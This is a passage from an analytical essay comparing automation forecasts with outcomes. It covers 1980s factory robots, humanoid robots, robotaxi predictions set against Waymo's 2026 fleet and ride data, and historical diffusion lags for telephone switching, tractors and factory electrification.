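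Hunt and Hunt based their low forecast on economic growth of about 2 percent a year and their high forecast on 3.5 percent. The American economy grew by about 4 percent a year from 1983 to 1990, yet manufacturers bought fewer robots than in the low forecast, so slow economic growth does not explain the shortfall.

### Why orders stalled

The first problem was that robot sales depended heavily on a few car companies. GMFanuc, a joint venture of General Motors and the Japanese firm Fanuc, was the largest seller of robots in the United States, and at first 85 to 90 percent of its business was with car makers. The car makers then cancelled $90 million of orders, citing slow sales and a shortage of cash. GMFanuc's sales fell to $103 million in 1987 but recovered to $223 million by 1990, partly because the company found customers in other industries.

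Robots were also expensive to install. Tanner and Adolfson estimated that a single machine-loading robot cost $55,000, but that design, conveyors, controls, safety rails, training and lost production during start-up brought the total to $125,000. Halving the robot's price would have cut that total by only 22 percent. On a welding line with twelve robots, the robots made up about a third of the $2.5 million cost.

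The Michigan survey found that companies required a robot to pay for itself in two to three years. To recover $125,000 in two years, a robot that displaced one worker on each of two shifts had to save $31,250 a year per worker, before maintenance and power. Over three years, it had to save about $20,800. If the plant ran only one shift, the robot displaced one worker, who had to cost twice as much. Car plants paid some of the highest wages in manufacturing, so they could meet this test when many other factories could not.

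When Ayres and Miller asked companies about their reasons for adopting robots, both users and prospective users ranked lower labor costs first. Many users said the investment would not pay without a dramatic cut in direct labor, and that their financial analysts often considered claims about quality and flexibility "nebulous".

The Commerce Department gave similar reasons for the slow American market. Unskilled and semi-skilled workers were plentiful and cost less than robots, and many factories had old machinery that was hard to combine with robots. It also blamed the robot makers. Their early machines were often too complicated, and buyers who had expected unrealistic productivity gains turned to foreign suppliers.

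Shipments of American-made robots fell from $225.5 million in 1984 to $150.6 million in 1989, but imports rose from $88.4 million to $181.4 million. Together, ignoring exports, they came to $314 million in 1984 and $332 million in 1989. The market was therefore nearly flat over those five years, although forecasters had expected it to grow by more than a third every year. In 1989 American robot makers used only 54 percent of their production capacity, so a forecast of robot numbers based on what the factories could build would have been too high by almost a factor of two for that reason alone.

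The forecasts also relied on robots doing assembly, which they could not yet do well. In 1980 almost half of General Motors' robots were welders. The company planned to have 14,000 robots by 1990, with 5,000 doing assembly, more than any other job. It planned to install about three quarters of the assembly robots after 1985. Hunt and Hunt thought this would probably require new technology or reorganized factories. At the end of the decade, the car industry's main uses of robots were still welding, painting and handling materials, according to the Commerce Department.

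People at the time often explained the shortfall by comparing the United States with Japan, where labor was scarcer and companies bought many more robots. The comparison explains why Japan had more robots but explains less about growth. The U.S. International Trade Commission put the world total at about 50,000 in 1982, with 64 percent, or 32,000, in Japan. Japan had 176,000 in 1991, so its stock grew about 5.5-fold, while the American stock grew about 5.3-fold. International counts are unreliable because countries define robots differently, but on these figures even the world's leading user fell short of the sevenfold to fourteenfold growth that Hunt and Hunt forecast for the United States.

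### What robots could do in theory

The Carnegie-Mellon study by Ayres and Miller instead examined what share of each job robots could do. For painters, companies estimated that robots then on sale could do 30 to 100 percent of the jobs, with a weighted average of 44 percent. For assemblers, the average was 10 percent for robots then on sale and 30 percent for future robots with simple senses.

Ayres and Miller applied these shares to nearly 3 million metalworkers and estimated that robots could replace about half a million of them at the time and a million later. They then assumed that similar tasks in other industries were equally replaceable, which raised the totals to 1 million and 3 million out of 8 million operatives. The estimate was a capacity ceiling that left out N, the number of robots anyone would build.

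Later studies supported the ceiling that the 16 companies had estimated. *Computer Integrated Manufacturing and Employment* (Ayres, Brautzsch and Mori, 1987) compared it with an engineering study that sorted metal-cutting machines by the kind of work they did. The engineering study found that simple robots could run 9 to 16 percent of the machines and robots with sensors up to 47 percent, compared with the companies' estimates of 14 and 40 percent. A Japanese survey with 474 respondents also gave broadly consistent results.

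Agreeing on how many jobs robots could do in theory did not help anyone predict how many they would do. Ayres and Miller had thought it conceivable that more sophisticated robots would replace almost all factory operatives by 2025. In 2019 American factories had about 293,000 robots, according to the trade magazine Control Design. If each robot did the work of two people, together they did the work of fewer than 600,000. If each did the work of 3.3, the total was just under a million, about the number of jobs Ayres and Miller had said the robots of 1981 could do in theory. They had expected the change to take at least twenty years, but after almost forty, manufacturers had not clearly passed even the ceiling for the robots of 1981.

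### Forecasting the whole economy

The economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin traced what computers and robots would do to jobs throughout the economy, including jobs in the industries that make the machines. They used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other industry, and separated workers into 53 occupations. In *The future impact of automation on workers* (1986), they concluded that automation need not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the transition went smoothly.

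American unemployment was about 4 percent in 2000, so the main conclusion was right. This is a weak test of the method, though, partly because the condition "if the transition went smoothly" makes the forecast compatible with a bad outcome too. Ayres and colleagues criticized the model for leaving out the extra demand that arises when automation makes goods cheaper. They also pointed out that its tables were old, with the latest from 1977, and that new machines could affect national employment by less than the model's margin of error.

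Leontief had been gloomier in a 1982 essay he wrote on his own. He warned of a chronic rise in unemployment from one business cycle to the next and doubted that labor would remain the main factor of production. According to a 2016 review of the essay on the economics blog Conversable Economist, unemployment had not risen steadily, but incomes had become much more unequal.

His essay appeared in September 1982, the month unemployment passed 10 percent. Hunt and Hunt had warned that recessions make people blame machines for job losses that a recovery will reverse. Their example was the recession of 1961, when Walter Buckingham wrote that 160,000 unemployed people in Detroit would probably never make cars again, partly because of automation. Employment in the car industry reached new records a few years later.

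### Robots by 2030, and humanoids

Large forecasts of robot displacement have continued. In 2019 the consultancy Oxford Economics predicted that robots would displace 20 million manufacturing jobs worldwide by 2030. If each robot displaces two jobs, that would take 10 million additional robots. At the end of 2025 there were 5 million in operation, including those already working when the forecast came out. If factories keep installing 600,000 a year and never retire any, the total will reach 8 million at the end of 2030. Even at 3.3 jobs per robot, it would take 6 million new robots to displace 20 million jobs, more than are working today. The forecast will probably come true only if robot sales rise several-fold very soon or each robot replaces far more people than past robots did.

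Humanoid robots could raise sales that much, since their makers want them to fit into workplaces designed for people, without the conveyors and guard rails that made up so much of the cost in the 1980s. But they have so far fallen well short of their targets. In January 2025 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla planned to build about 10,000 Optimus robots that year, and that he expected several thousand to be doing useful things by the end of the year. A year later he said that Optimus was still in research and development and that Tesla's factories were not using it in any material way.

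The American startup Figure said in 2025 that its first production line could make up to 12,000 humanoids a year. TechRepublic's report on the first half of 2026 gave Chinese makers 97 percent of the world's shipments. Out of the roughly 25,000 humanoids that IDC counted in those six months, that leaves about 750 for Figure, Tesla and every other maker outside China. (Robots that a company keeps for its own factories may not count as shipments.)

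Chinese makers have come much closer to mass production, but only about 7,500 of the humanoids that IDC counted went into real-world work. If each replaced one worker on each of two shifts, together they would replace 15,000 workers. That is probably an overestimate. Hunt and Hunt based their one-for-one rate on interviews with companies that had used robots for years, and few companies have comparable experience with humanoids.

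Tesla is aiming for 20,000 robots a week, about twenty times what all makers together shipped per week in early 2026. That target could be reached if growth continues. Shipments rose 272 percent, according to a TechRepublic headline, and an industry that grew that much every year would multiply its output twentyfold in a little over two years. Factory robots never grew nearly that fast in the 1980s, when even optimists expected about 45 percent a year.

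## Self-driving car forecasts and what became of them

Between 2016 and 2019, forecasters and company executives made dated promises about robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Two of these promises specified a number of cars, an output per car and a date. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now has enough cars on the road to test the promised output per car as well as the dates.

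### RethinkX's 26 million cars

In *Rethinking Transportation 2020-2030*, a report from the think tank RethinkX, Arbib and Seba (2017) predicted that robotaxi fleets would carry 95 percent of American passenger miles within ten years of regulators approving self-driving cars. (A passenger mile is one person carried one mile.) They expected approval in 2021. They thought cheap rides would raise total travel from 4 trillion passenger miles in 2015 to 6 trillion in 2030, and that only 26 million robotaxis would be needed to carry 5.7 trillion of those miles, in a country that had about 247 million cars.

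The fleet could be so small because each car would be in use more of the time. A private car is in use about 4 percent of the time and covers some 11,300 miles a year. Arbib and Seba assumed that a robotaxi would be in use 40 percent of the time, which implies about 113,000 miles a year.

The forecasters ran the capacity arithmetic backward, dividing the travel people would want by what a car could carry to find how many cars were needed. They concluded that the supply of vehicles would not delay adoption. On their numbers that was right, since Americans were buying 18 million new vehicles a year. The date of adoption therefore depended on when the cars would work, when regulators would allow them and how cheap the rides would be.

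Dividing 5.7 trillion by 26 million gives about 219,000 passenger miles per car per year. If each car drives 113,000 miles a year, it must carry an average of 1.94 people, counting empty miles, which it drives with no passenger aboard. Arbib and Seba put the average for ordinary cars at 1.5. They expected some of the fleet to be shared vans and small buses, which would raise the figure, but they made little allowance for empty miles. In California, 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in the third quarter of 2026 were empty, according to state regulator data reported by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

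| | RethinkX's figures | Same mileage, today's empty miles and occupancy | Waymo's mileage as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven per car per year | 113,000 | 113,000 | 50,000 |
| Share of miles with a passenger | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| People aboard on those miles | 1.94 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Passenger miles per car per year | 219,000 | 88,000 | 39,000 |
| Cars needed for 5.7 trillion | 26 million | 65 million | 146 million |

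The mileage in the last column comes from dividing the roughly 50 million miles a quarter in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) by a fleet of about 4,000 cars. The result is probably a little low, because the fleet was growing. The share of empty miles also varies, and the second quarter's 41.1 percent would lower the 65 million to 57 million.

A private car that drives 11,300 miles a year with 1.5 people aboard produces about 17,000 passenger miles. RethinkX expected a robotaxi to produce thirteen times as many, but a Waymo car produces a little over twice as many.

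### Sixteen cents a mile

Arbib and Seba expected people to give up their cars because robotaxis would be cheaper. They calculated that a robotaxi would cost 16 cents a mile in 2021, compared with 65 cents for buying and running a new gasoline car and 34 cents for running one already paid for.

RethinkX used its cost per mile driven, 16 cents, as the cost per mile for a lone passenger, which ignored the miles a car drives empty. If 48 percent of miles are empty, the cost rises to about 31 cents, and someone who already owns a car saves almost nothing by switching. The 16 cents also included 6 cents for wear on the vehicle over 500,000 miles, which implies a car that costs about $30,000. Waymo does not publish what its cars cost, but in 2021 its then chief executive, John Krafcik, compared the price of a fully equipped one to a Mercedes S-Class. At $120,000 a car, with 48 percent of miles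 empty and RethinkX's other assumptions unchanged, a mile with a passenger aboard costs about 65 cents, the same as in a new gasoline car.

Actual fares are much higher than that. Sacra, a research site that covers private companies, estimated Waymo's revenue in February 2026 at $355 million a year. Waymo was then providing 400,000 to 450,000 rides a week, so a ride brought in about $16. A typical ride in California is about four miles long, so the price was nearly $4 a mile. Waymo's fares probably aren't well above its costs. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026), although the division also includes other businesses.

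At these prices, robotaxis compete with taxis and Uber but hardly at all with privately owned cars. Better engineering in 2021 would not have changed that unless it had also made robotaxis several times cheaper.

### A million trips a day

In March 2018 Waymo announced in *Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* that it would add up to 20,000 electric Jaguars to its fleet "in the next few years", enough for about a million trips on a typical day, or about 50 per car. Jaguar Land Rover said it would build the cars in the first two years of production and that they would join the service from 2020, so 2022 is a reasonable deadline for the promise. In May 2018 Waymo agreed to take up to 62,000 minivans from Fiat Chrysler. At 50 trips per vehicle, the two orders would have provided up to 4.1 million trips a day.

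Fifty trips a day is hard to fit into 24 hours. In California, a Waymo ride now averages 4.25 miles with the passenger aboard, but the car drives about 8.2 miles for each ride. Fifty rides would require 408 miles of driving. At an average of 20 miles an hour, which is fast for a city, that would take more than 20 hours, leaving less than four for charging and cleaning. With no empty miles, the same trips would take under 11 hours.

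Other companies made more ambitious forecasts with less explanation. Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer wrote in September 2016 that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. In 2021, Lyft sold its self-driving division to a subsidiary of Toyota.

In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. His forecast needed no new factory because he was counting cars that customers already owned or would soon buy, which a software update was supposed to turn into robotaxis. Tesla built its millionth car in March 2020, so he was right about the number of cars. But the software could not drive without supervision, so each car's output as a robotaxi was zero. Tesla opened a small paid service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat.

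The roboticist Rodney Brooks made better forecasts. On January 1, 2018 he posted a list of dated predictions on his blog, and he has scored them every January since. He thought a driverless taxi service was possible in 2021 at the earliest in a restricted part of one major American city, in 2025 in ten cities, and in 2028 in 50 of the 100 largest. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020, slightly ahead of his first date, and reached its tenth city in early 2026. It now operates in 15 cities and lists 15 more as next, according to Hong, so 50 by 2028 looks unlikely. Brooks was too pessimistic about when a service could pick up and drop off anywhere within its area. He did not expect one before 2032, but Waymo's service in San Francisco already comes close.

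### Why the cars came late

Self-driving cars could handle ordinary traffic years before companies could safely remove the human driver, because there are many kinds of rare situations and each is hard to test. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than human drivers'. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. Companies can learn sooner from simulation and minor crashes, but real miles accumulate slowly. Waymo passed 300 million autonomous miles only in 2026, according to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as quoted in 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

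Nine days before Waymo announced its Jaguar robotaxis, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and discarded its record of her movement each time the label changed. Uber's engineers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber stopped testing on public roads for months and sold its self-driving unit at the end of 2020.

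In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later, and regulators said Cruise had not been open with them about the dragging. Cruise took all of its roughly 950 cars off the road. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion.

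Robotaxis share their software, so one serious mistake can stop a whole fleet at once and cut u to zero, whereas a serious mistake by a human taxi driver stops only that driver. Waymo had a milder version of a fleet-wide stop in 2026, when it kept its cars off freeways for more than two months.

Waymo's own plan allows a rough estimate of how much of the delay was due to technology that did not yet work and how much to diffusion lag. Waymo planned to add the Jaguars to its service in 2020 and to have 20,000 of them by 2022. It opened its San Francisco service, its first in a dense city, to everyone in June 2024, and it now plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. The start was about four years late, and the finish will be about five years late if the plan holds. By this estimate, Waymo spent roughly four of the five years making the cars work well enough.

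The answer changes if we count the technology as working from October 2020, when driverless rides became available to the public near Phoenix. Then the start was less than a year late, and most of the delay came afterward. The San Francisco date seems better because Phoenix's suburbs have wide streets and little rain, and every harder place required more engineering and testing. That extra work is part of the reason Waymo still had only about 700 cars in the summer of 2024. Cost and permits also slowed expansion. California did not let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, at all hours, until August 2023.

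### Counting cars and rides in 2026

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). This agrees with Bloomberg's city-by-city counts, which *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) listed in September. Those counts were more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles, 500 in Phoenix and 300 in Austin, with smaller fleets elsewhere, for a total of more than 3,600.

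Ride counts conflict. Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026), the English edition of the same post, has an estimate in its title equal to about 920,000 rides a week. Sacra puts the number at more than 500,000 a week in early November. Alphabet's latest count is from April, when Pichai (2026) said in *Q1 2026 earnings call* that Waymo had passed 500,000 rides a week. He gave no new number in July, in *Q2 2026 earnings call*.

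According to California data, Waymo completed 1.53 million rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week. For the national total to reach 4 million a month, the roughly 1,600 cars in other states would have had to provide nearly 2.5 million rides, or about 50 per car per day, compared with about 24 in California.

Waymo's mileage implies a lower total. If Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter nationally and drove 33.3 million of them in California, about 17 million remain for the other states. At 8.2 miles per ride, that is about 157,000 rides a week. Adding California's September rate brings the total to about 514,000. Waymo therefore probably provided between 500,000 and 550,000 rides a week in the autumn of 2026, and the estimate of 4 million a month is nearly double that.

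Using 500,000 a week, Waymo's miss divides as follows.

| | 2018 plan | Autumn 2026 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 20,000 | 4,000 | 5 times |
| Trips per car per day | 50 | 18 | 2.8 times |
| Trips per day | 1,000,000 | 71,000 | 14 times |

Fleet size accounts for about three fifths of the gap in proportional terms, and trips per car account for the rest. The comparison is generous to Waymo because it uses a date four years after the company's own deadline. Counting the minivans would make the shortfall larger, but that order was also for "up to" a certain number, and Waymo retired its minivans in 2023.

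Waymo will reach the forecast fleet size before it reaches the forecast number of daily trips. If it has 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 and they still average 18 trips a day, they will provide about 360,000 trips a day. A million trips a day would take about 56,000 cars, which Waymo will have around the middle of 2029 if the fleet doubles every year after 2027. If rides instead double every year from today's level, Waymo will reach a million a day in the middle of 2030. On these assumptions, the fleet would reach the forecast size about five years late, and daily trips would reach the forecast number seven or eight years late.

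### Cars without passengers

Waymo's cars drove 18 percent more miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second but provided 3 percent fewer rides, while miles with no ride assigned rose by half. Someone counting cars or miles would have concluded that the service was growing fast.

Hubbard suggests three explanations, which could all be true. The fleet may have grown faster than demand during a weak July and August. Waymo may have been sending cars into areas it was about to open. The cars may have been badly spread out while freeway driving was only partly back. Only the first would mean that Waymo had run short of customers, and one summer is weak evidence of that, since rides set a record in September.

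Uber and Lyft drivers also covered around 40 percent of their miles without a passenger, according to studies from the late 2010s. Forecasters could have known this in 2017. The share of empty miles may fall as a service matures, since more customers in an area mean a shorter drive to the next one. An earlier analysis that Hubbard cites found that the share of Waymo's miles with a passenger aboard had risen from 45 percent to about 58 percent. About half of that gain was lost in the latest quarter.

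Waymo's cars also still need people. When a car's software can't determine what to do, the car can stop and request help from a remote worker. California recorded 161,824 of these remote-assistance stops in the quarter, about four for every 100 rides, or one every 206 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. Stops also happen on empty miles, so more empty driving means more remote work for the same number of rides.

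These stops take little labor. If each one takes five minutes of a worker's time, the quarter's stops used about 13,500 hours, or the full-time work of 30 people. Providing the same rides with human drivers, at two trips an hour, would have taken about 4,500 people. The real number of remote workers must be higher than 30, since some have to be waiting when calls come in, and a fleet also needs cleaners, mechanics and people to collect stranded cars. Even several hundred support workers would leave most of the labor saving intact. Empty miles and expensive cars do far more than support labor to keep robotaxis from being cheap.

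### What RethinkX got right

In 2025 RethinkX defended its forecast. Libby, in *From Prediction to Reality*, points out that no robotaxi service existed in 2017 and that companies have since opened services in the United States and China, starting in large cities as Arbib and Seba had predicted. The cars now make left turns and drive without a safety driver, which skeptics had said they would never do. Sales of electric cars, which made up 1.3 percent of the world's car sales in 2017, have grown enormously. Libby argues that ridership is growing exponentially and that anyone who doubts the threat to carmakers now has to explain why.

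Most of this is true, and it supports the direction of the forecast but gives little support for its dates. Arbib and Seba expected sales of new gasoline cars to end and car dealers to disappear by 2024. Libby's own figure for American car sales in 2025 is about 16 million, down from 18 million. The essay also describes autonomous electric cars as "essentially science fiction" at the time of the forecast, although Arbib and Seba claimed to assume only existing technology. If the essay is right about the state of the technology in 2017, the forecast's main premise was false.

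Recent growth is a stronger defense. Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. In February 2026 it operated in six metropolitan areas and planned to add more than 20 cities that year (Waymo, 2026). By late October it had reached 15 areas. That month it added nearly 250 square miles of service in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026). It raised $16 billion in February and borrowed $5 billion in the autumn. In California its collisions fell from 291 in the second quarter to 201 in the third, even though its cars drove more.

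To meet its target for the end of 2027, Waymo would have to grow from 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months, which is close to quadrupling every year. According to Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, the company also wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. That goal is an early test of the plan, and in early November Waymo still had about 4,000. In California, rides in September were 50 percent higher than a year earlier, but only 8 percent above the peak in April.

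At 1.5 people per car, Waymo's cars carry about 156 million passenger miles a year, or 0.004 percent of the 4 trillion that Americans traveled in 2015. Reaching 5.7 trillion by the end of 2030 would take almost fourteenfold growth every year. If RethinkX's ten years began in 2024, when the technology worked in a dense city, Waymo or its rivals would have to nearly quadruple their traffic every year until 2034, sustaining the pace of Waymo's current plan for eight years.

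The logistic equation gives later dates. If robotaxi traffic doubles every year at first, robotaxis reach half of all passenger miles around 2041. If it grows by 50 percent a year at first, as rides in California did in the year to September, the date is around 2051. These dates are illustrations, since nobody knows whether half of all travel will ever move to robotaxis, and a sharp fall in ride prices could speed up adoption. The supply of cars may also still become the bottleneck. At Waymo's present passenger miles per car, 5.7 trillion passenger miles would take 146 million vehicles, about nine years of American car sales.

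### Drivers

RethinkX warned that self-driving vehicles could eliminate up to 5 million American jobs, including 3.5 million truck drivers' jobs. Waymo's cars now make 26 million trips a year. If a full-time ride-hail driver completes two trips an hour for 1,800 hours a year, or 3,600 trips, then by the same arithmetic Waymo's cars do the work of about 7,200 drivers, or 1.8 per car. That is 0.14 percent of the 5 million jobs.

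Some of those 7,200 worker-equivalents represent trips that people would otherwise have made by bus or not at all, so displacement is probably lower. Uber's count of its drivers and couriers worldwide rose from 3.9 million at the end of 2018 to more than 8 million in 2025. That count includes food delivery and anyone who worked even briefly in a month, so it is a poor measure of full-time jobs, but it rules out a general collapse in demand for human drivers.

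Local effects can be larger. About 5,000 of the 7,200 worker-equivalents are in California, mostly around San Francisco and Los Angeles. The research firm YipitData estimated that by the spring of 2025 Waymo took about a quarter of ride-hail spending in its San Francisco service area. A driver there can lose a good deal of income without any visible change in national employment figures. Ride-hail work also shrinks differently from factory work, because drivers who get fewer trips an hour may keep driving for less money, and nobody records a layoff.

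Trucks were supposed to account for most of the jobs lost to self-driving vehicles, but driverless trucking has barely started. Arbib and Seba assumed that truck fuel use in the United States would halve between 2020 and 2030 as driverless electric trucks took over. Aurora, which bought Uber's self-driving unit, began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025, with a single truck. It planned to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. If it met that target and each truck did the work of three drivers, the fleet would do the work of about 600 drivers.

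The federal wage survey counted about 1.75 million drivers of heavy trucks in 2017 and a little over 2 million in 2024. Freight volumes, turnover and pay have affected that number far more than automation has so far, and 600 drivers would be 0.03 percent of the 2024 total. In 2026, driverless taxis were further along than driverless trucks, even though the case for replacing truck drivers is stronger on paper, because a long-haul truck can run for many more hours a day than the 11 that the law allows a human driver.

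## How long earlier technologies took to replace workers

Robotaxis and humanoid robots are so new that some of their delay may be because they don't work well enough yet. Older machines give a cleaner measure of the diffusion lag because historians know when they worked and when people stopped doing the job by hand. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) cites two surveys of such lags. In one, 21 innovations took an average of 15 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of their eventual use. In the other, most of the 265 innovations took between 15 and 30 years. Neither figure includes the time a technology needs to reach 10 percent, which was more than 30 years for the telephone switch.

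### The telephone switch

Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. AT&T, which ran most American telephones, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It finished converting to dial in June 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California.

Telephone service was not completely mechanized until 1978, although Congress heard at hearings in 1940 that this would happen within a few years. AT&T was well placed to move faster. It was the largest company in the country, had plenty of capital and made its own equipment, and operators were more than half of its workforce. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied the company because these advantages rule out many of the usual explanations for delay.

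Part of the early delay was technical. AT&T tested automatic switches in the early 1900s and found that they neither saved money nor gave better service than operators. Its engineers did not recommend them until 1917, and then only for large cities, where they expected to need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators. The telephone industry employed about 135,000 operators in 1920. If every exchange had changed over, the engineers' figure implied that the switches could have eliminated 94,000 to 108,000 of those jobs. But the number of operators rose to 182,000 in 1930, when 32 percent of AT&T's telephones had dials, and was still 153,000 in 1940, when 60 percent did.

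Dial telephones were nevertheless saving labor. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that switching to dial cut the number of telephone operators in a city by nearly half. If dial telephones were as common across the industry in 1940 as they were at AT&T, the industry would have needed about 218,000 operators without them, some 65,000 more than it had. Growth in calling offset most of that saving.

Much of the remaining delay came from how the business worked. Callers used to ask an operator for an exchange by name and then a four-digit number. They could not dial a name on a dial that had only numbers, so AT&T added letters next to the digits. It also had to rewire or rebuild exchanges, hand out new telephones and directories, teach customers to dial, find other ways to time calls and handle emergencies, and persuade regulators to approve new prices. Preparing an exchange usually took two to three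 years, although the changeover itself took a few minutes.

Feigenbaum and Gross put this into a small model. Each activity in the business, such as billing, involves its own task and also the switching of calls. Its cost per unit is

cost = 1 − (α/2) × (number of the two tasks automated) − β × (1 if both use the same method, otherwise 0)

where α is the saving from automating both tasks and β is the benefit of having them fit together. Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.2. With everything done by hand the cost is 0.80, and with everything automated it is 0.50. If the company automates only the switching, the cost rises to 0.85, because the billing department still expects tickets written by operators. Whenever β is more than half of α, automating the switching alone loses money even if the machine is free.

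AT&T automated telephone exchanges in big cities before small towns because connecting a call by hand cost more in a big city. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 subscribers and more than a billion for 45,000. Operators in big cities had to learn more exchanges and pass calls between more switchboards. Feigenbaum and Gross went through more than 26,000 newspaper pages to date the changeovers. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in their sample had at least one automatic exchange, compared with 31 percent of cities ranked 101 to 500 and 7 percent of smaller ones. AT&T automated exchanges in small towns as the switches improved and the towns grew.

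Size did not settle everything. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, in March 1939.

AT&T may have automated slowly because it was a regulated monopoly, although regulators let it earn a return on its capital, which gave it a reason to buy machines. State-owned telephone services were also slow. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia's transition lasted from 1912 to 1991. These comparisons can't show how fast competing companies would have automated.

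### What happened to the operators

In a second study, *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) followed the operators themselves. Women usually changed their names when they married, so historians have trouble finding them in a later census. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that amateur genealogists had posted online to trace about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They compared these operators with working women of the same age and background in the same neighborhoods, both in cities that had changed over and in cities that had not.

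Ten years later, operators whose city had changed over were 8 percentage points less likely than those elsewhere to still be telephone operators, a drop of about a third. Few found other work in the telephone industry. Operators over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all, and those who did work were more likely to have lower-paying jobs. Results were similar in a small government survey from the time. Of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 were back with the telephone company a year later, and 33 had jobs elsewhere, many after a spell of unemployment and at lower pay. The other 27 had no job.

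Younger women who would have become operators did better. After a changeover, the number of young operators in a city fell by 50 to 80 percent, which removed nearly 2 percent of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women, but their employment rate did not fall. More of them became secretaries or worked in restaurants, and most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. According to a 2021 Cato Institute brief by the same economists, working women aged 19 to 22 had jobs that paid about as well, while those aged 16 to 18 were more often in lower-paying ones. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Depression.

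Staff turnover helps explain the difference between the two groups. Turnover at AT&T was as high as 40 percent a year, according to internal memos. A company that loses 40 percent of its staff each year and hires nobody halves its workforce in about 16 months, so an exchange with two years' notice could cut many jobs without firing many people, though turnover did little to protect women who had made the job a career.

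### Tractors and farm wages

American farmers had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and still had about 3 million in 1960. Many economists thought farmers switched to tractors too slowly. Sally Clarke, for example, estimated that only about half of the Corn Belt farmers who should have had a tractor in 1929 owned one.

Manuelli and Seshadri tested whether farmers who simply minimized costs would have switched to tractors as slowly as real farmers did. They had prices, sales and technical details for almost every tractor model sold between 1919 and 1955. The average real price changed little after 1920, but the quality of the average tractor more than doubled. Real farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934 and doubled in the 1940s.

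Higher wages favor tractors because horses take more labor. Suppose plowing an acre with horses takes two hours of work plus $1 in other costs, and plowing it with a tractor takes half an hour plus $1.75. At 50 cents an hour, both cost $2. If the wage falls to 25 cents, the horses cost $1.50 and the tractor about $1.88. If it rises to $1, the horses cost $3 and the tractor $2.25. These numbers are invented, but farmers went through similar wage changes in the 1930s and 1940s.

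In the economists' model, farmers choose between tractors and horses each year at that year's prices and wages, with no delay for learning, borrowing or habit. The model closely tracks the actual number of tractors from 1910 to 1960. It implies that tractors and horses were such close substitutes that a 20 percent fall in the relative cost of tractor work would more than triple its use relative to horse work. The model predicts about 30 percent fewer tractors in the late 1950s if wages are held at their 1910 level, and far too few in every decade if tractor quality is held at its 1910 level.

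Manuelli and Seshadri chose the model's settings to match the data in 1910 and 1960, so only the years between test the model. They also smoothed prices and wages over five years, which has some of the same effect as slow adjustment. They took the improvement of tractors as given, though it required forty years of work.

If tractor quality and farm wages explain why tractors spread slowly, a forecaster in 1920 would have needed to predict both, and could not have fixed the error by allowing for stubborn farmers. The hours worked on American farms hardly changed between 1910 and 1930, although farmers had about 900,000 tractors by 1930, and then fell by 76 percent over the next forty years. Falling wages also slow automation in slumps, when people fear it most, because unemployment makes workers cheaper to hire.

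### Factories built for steam

Steam engines provided about 80 percent of the power for American factory machinery around 1900, and by 1929 electric motors provided about 78 percent. Devine (1983) calls this perhaps the fastest and most complete change in how Americans used energy, yet it took 45 years from the first use of an electric motor in a factory.

Factories installed electric motors before they gained much productivity from them. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to each machine. Builders gave these factories several floors to keep the machines close to the shaft. Many of the first owners to electrify replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. The larger savings came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work,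 build factories on one floor and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

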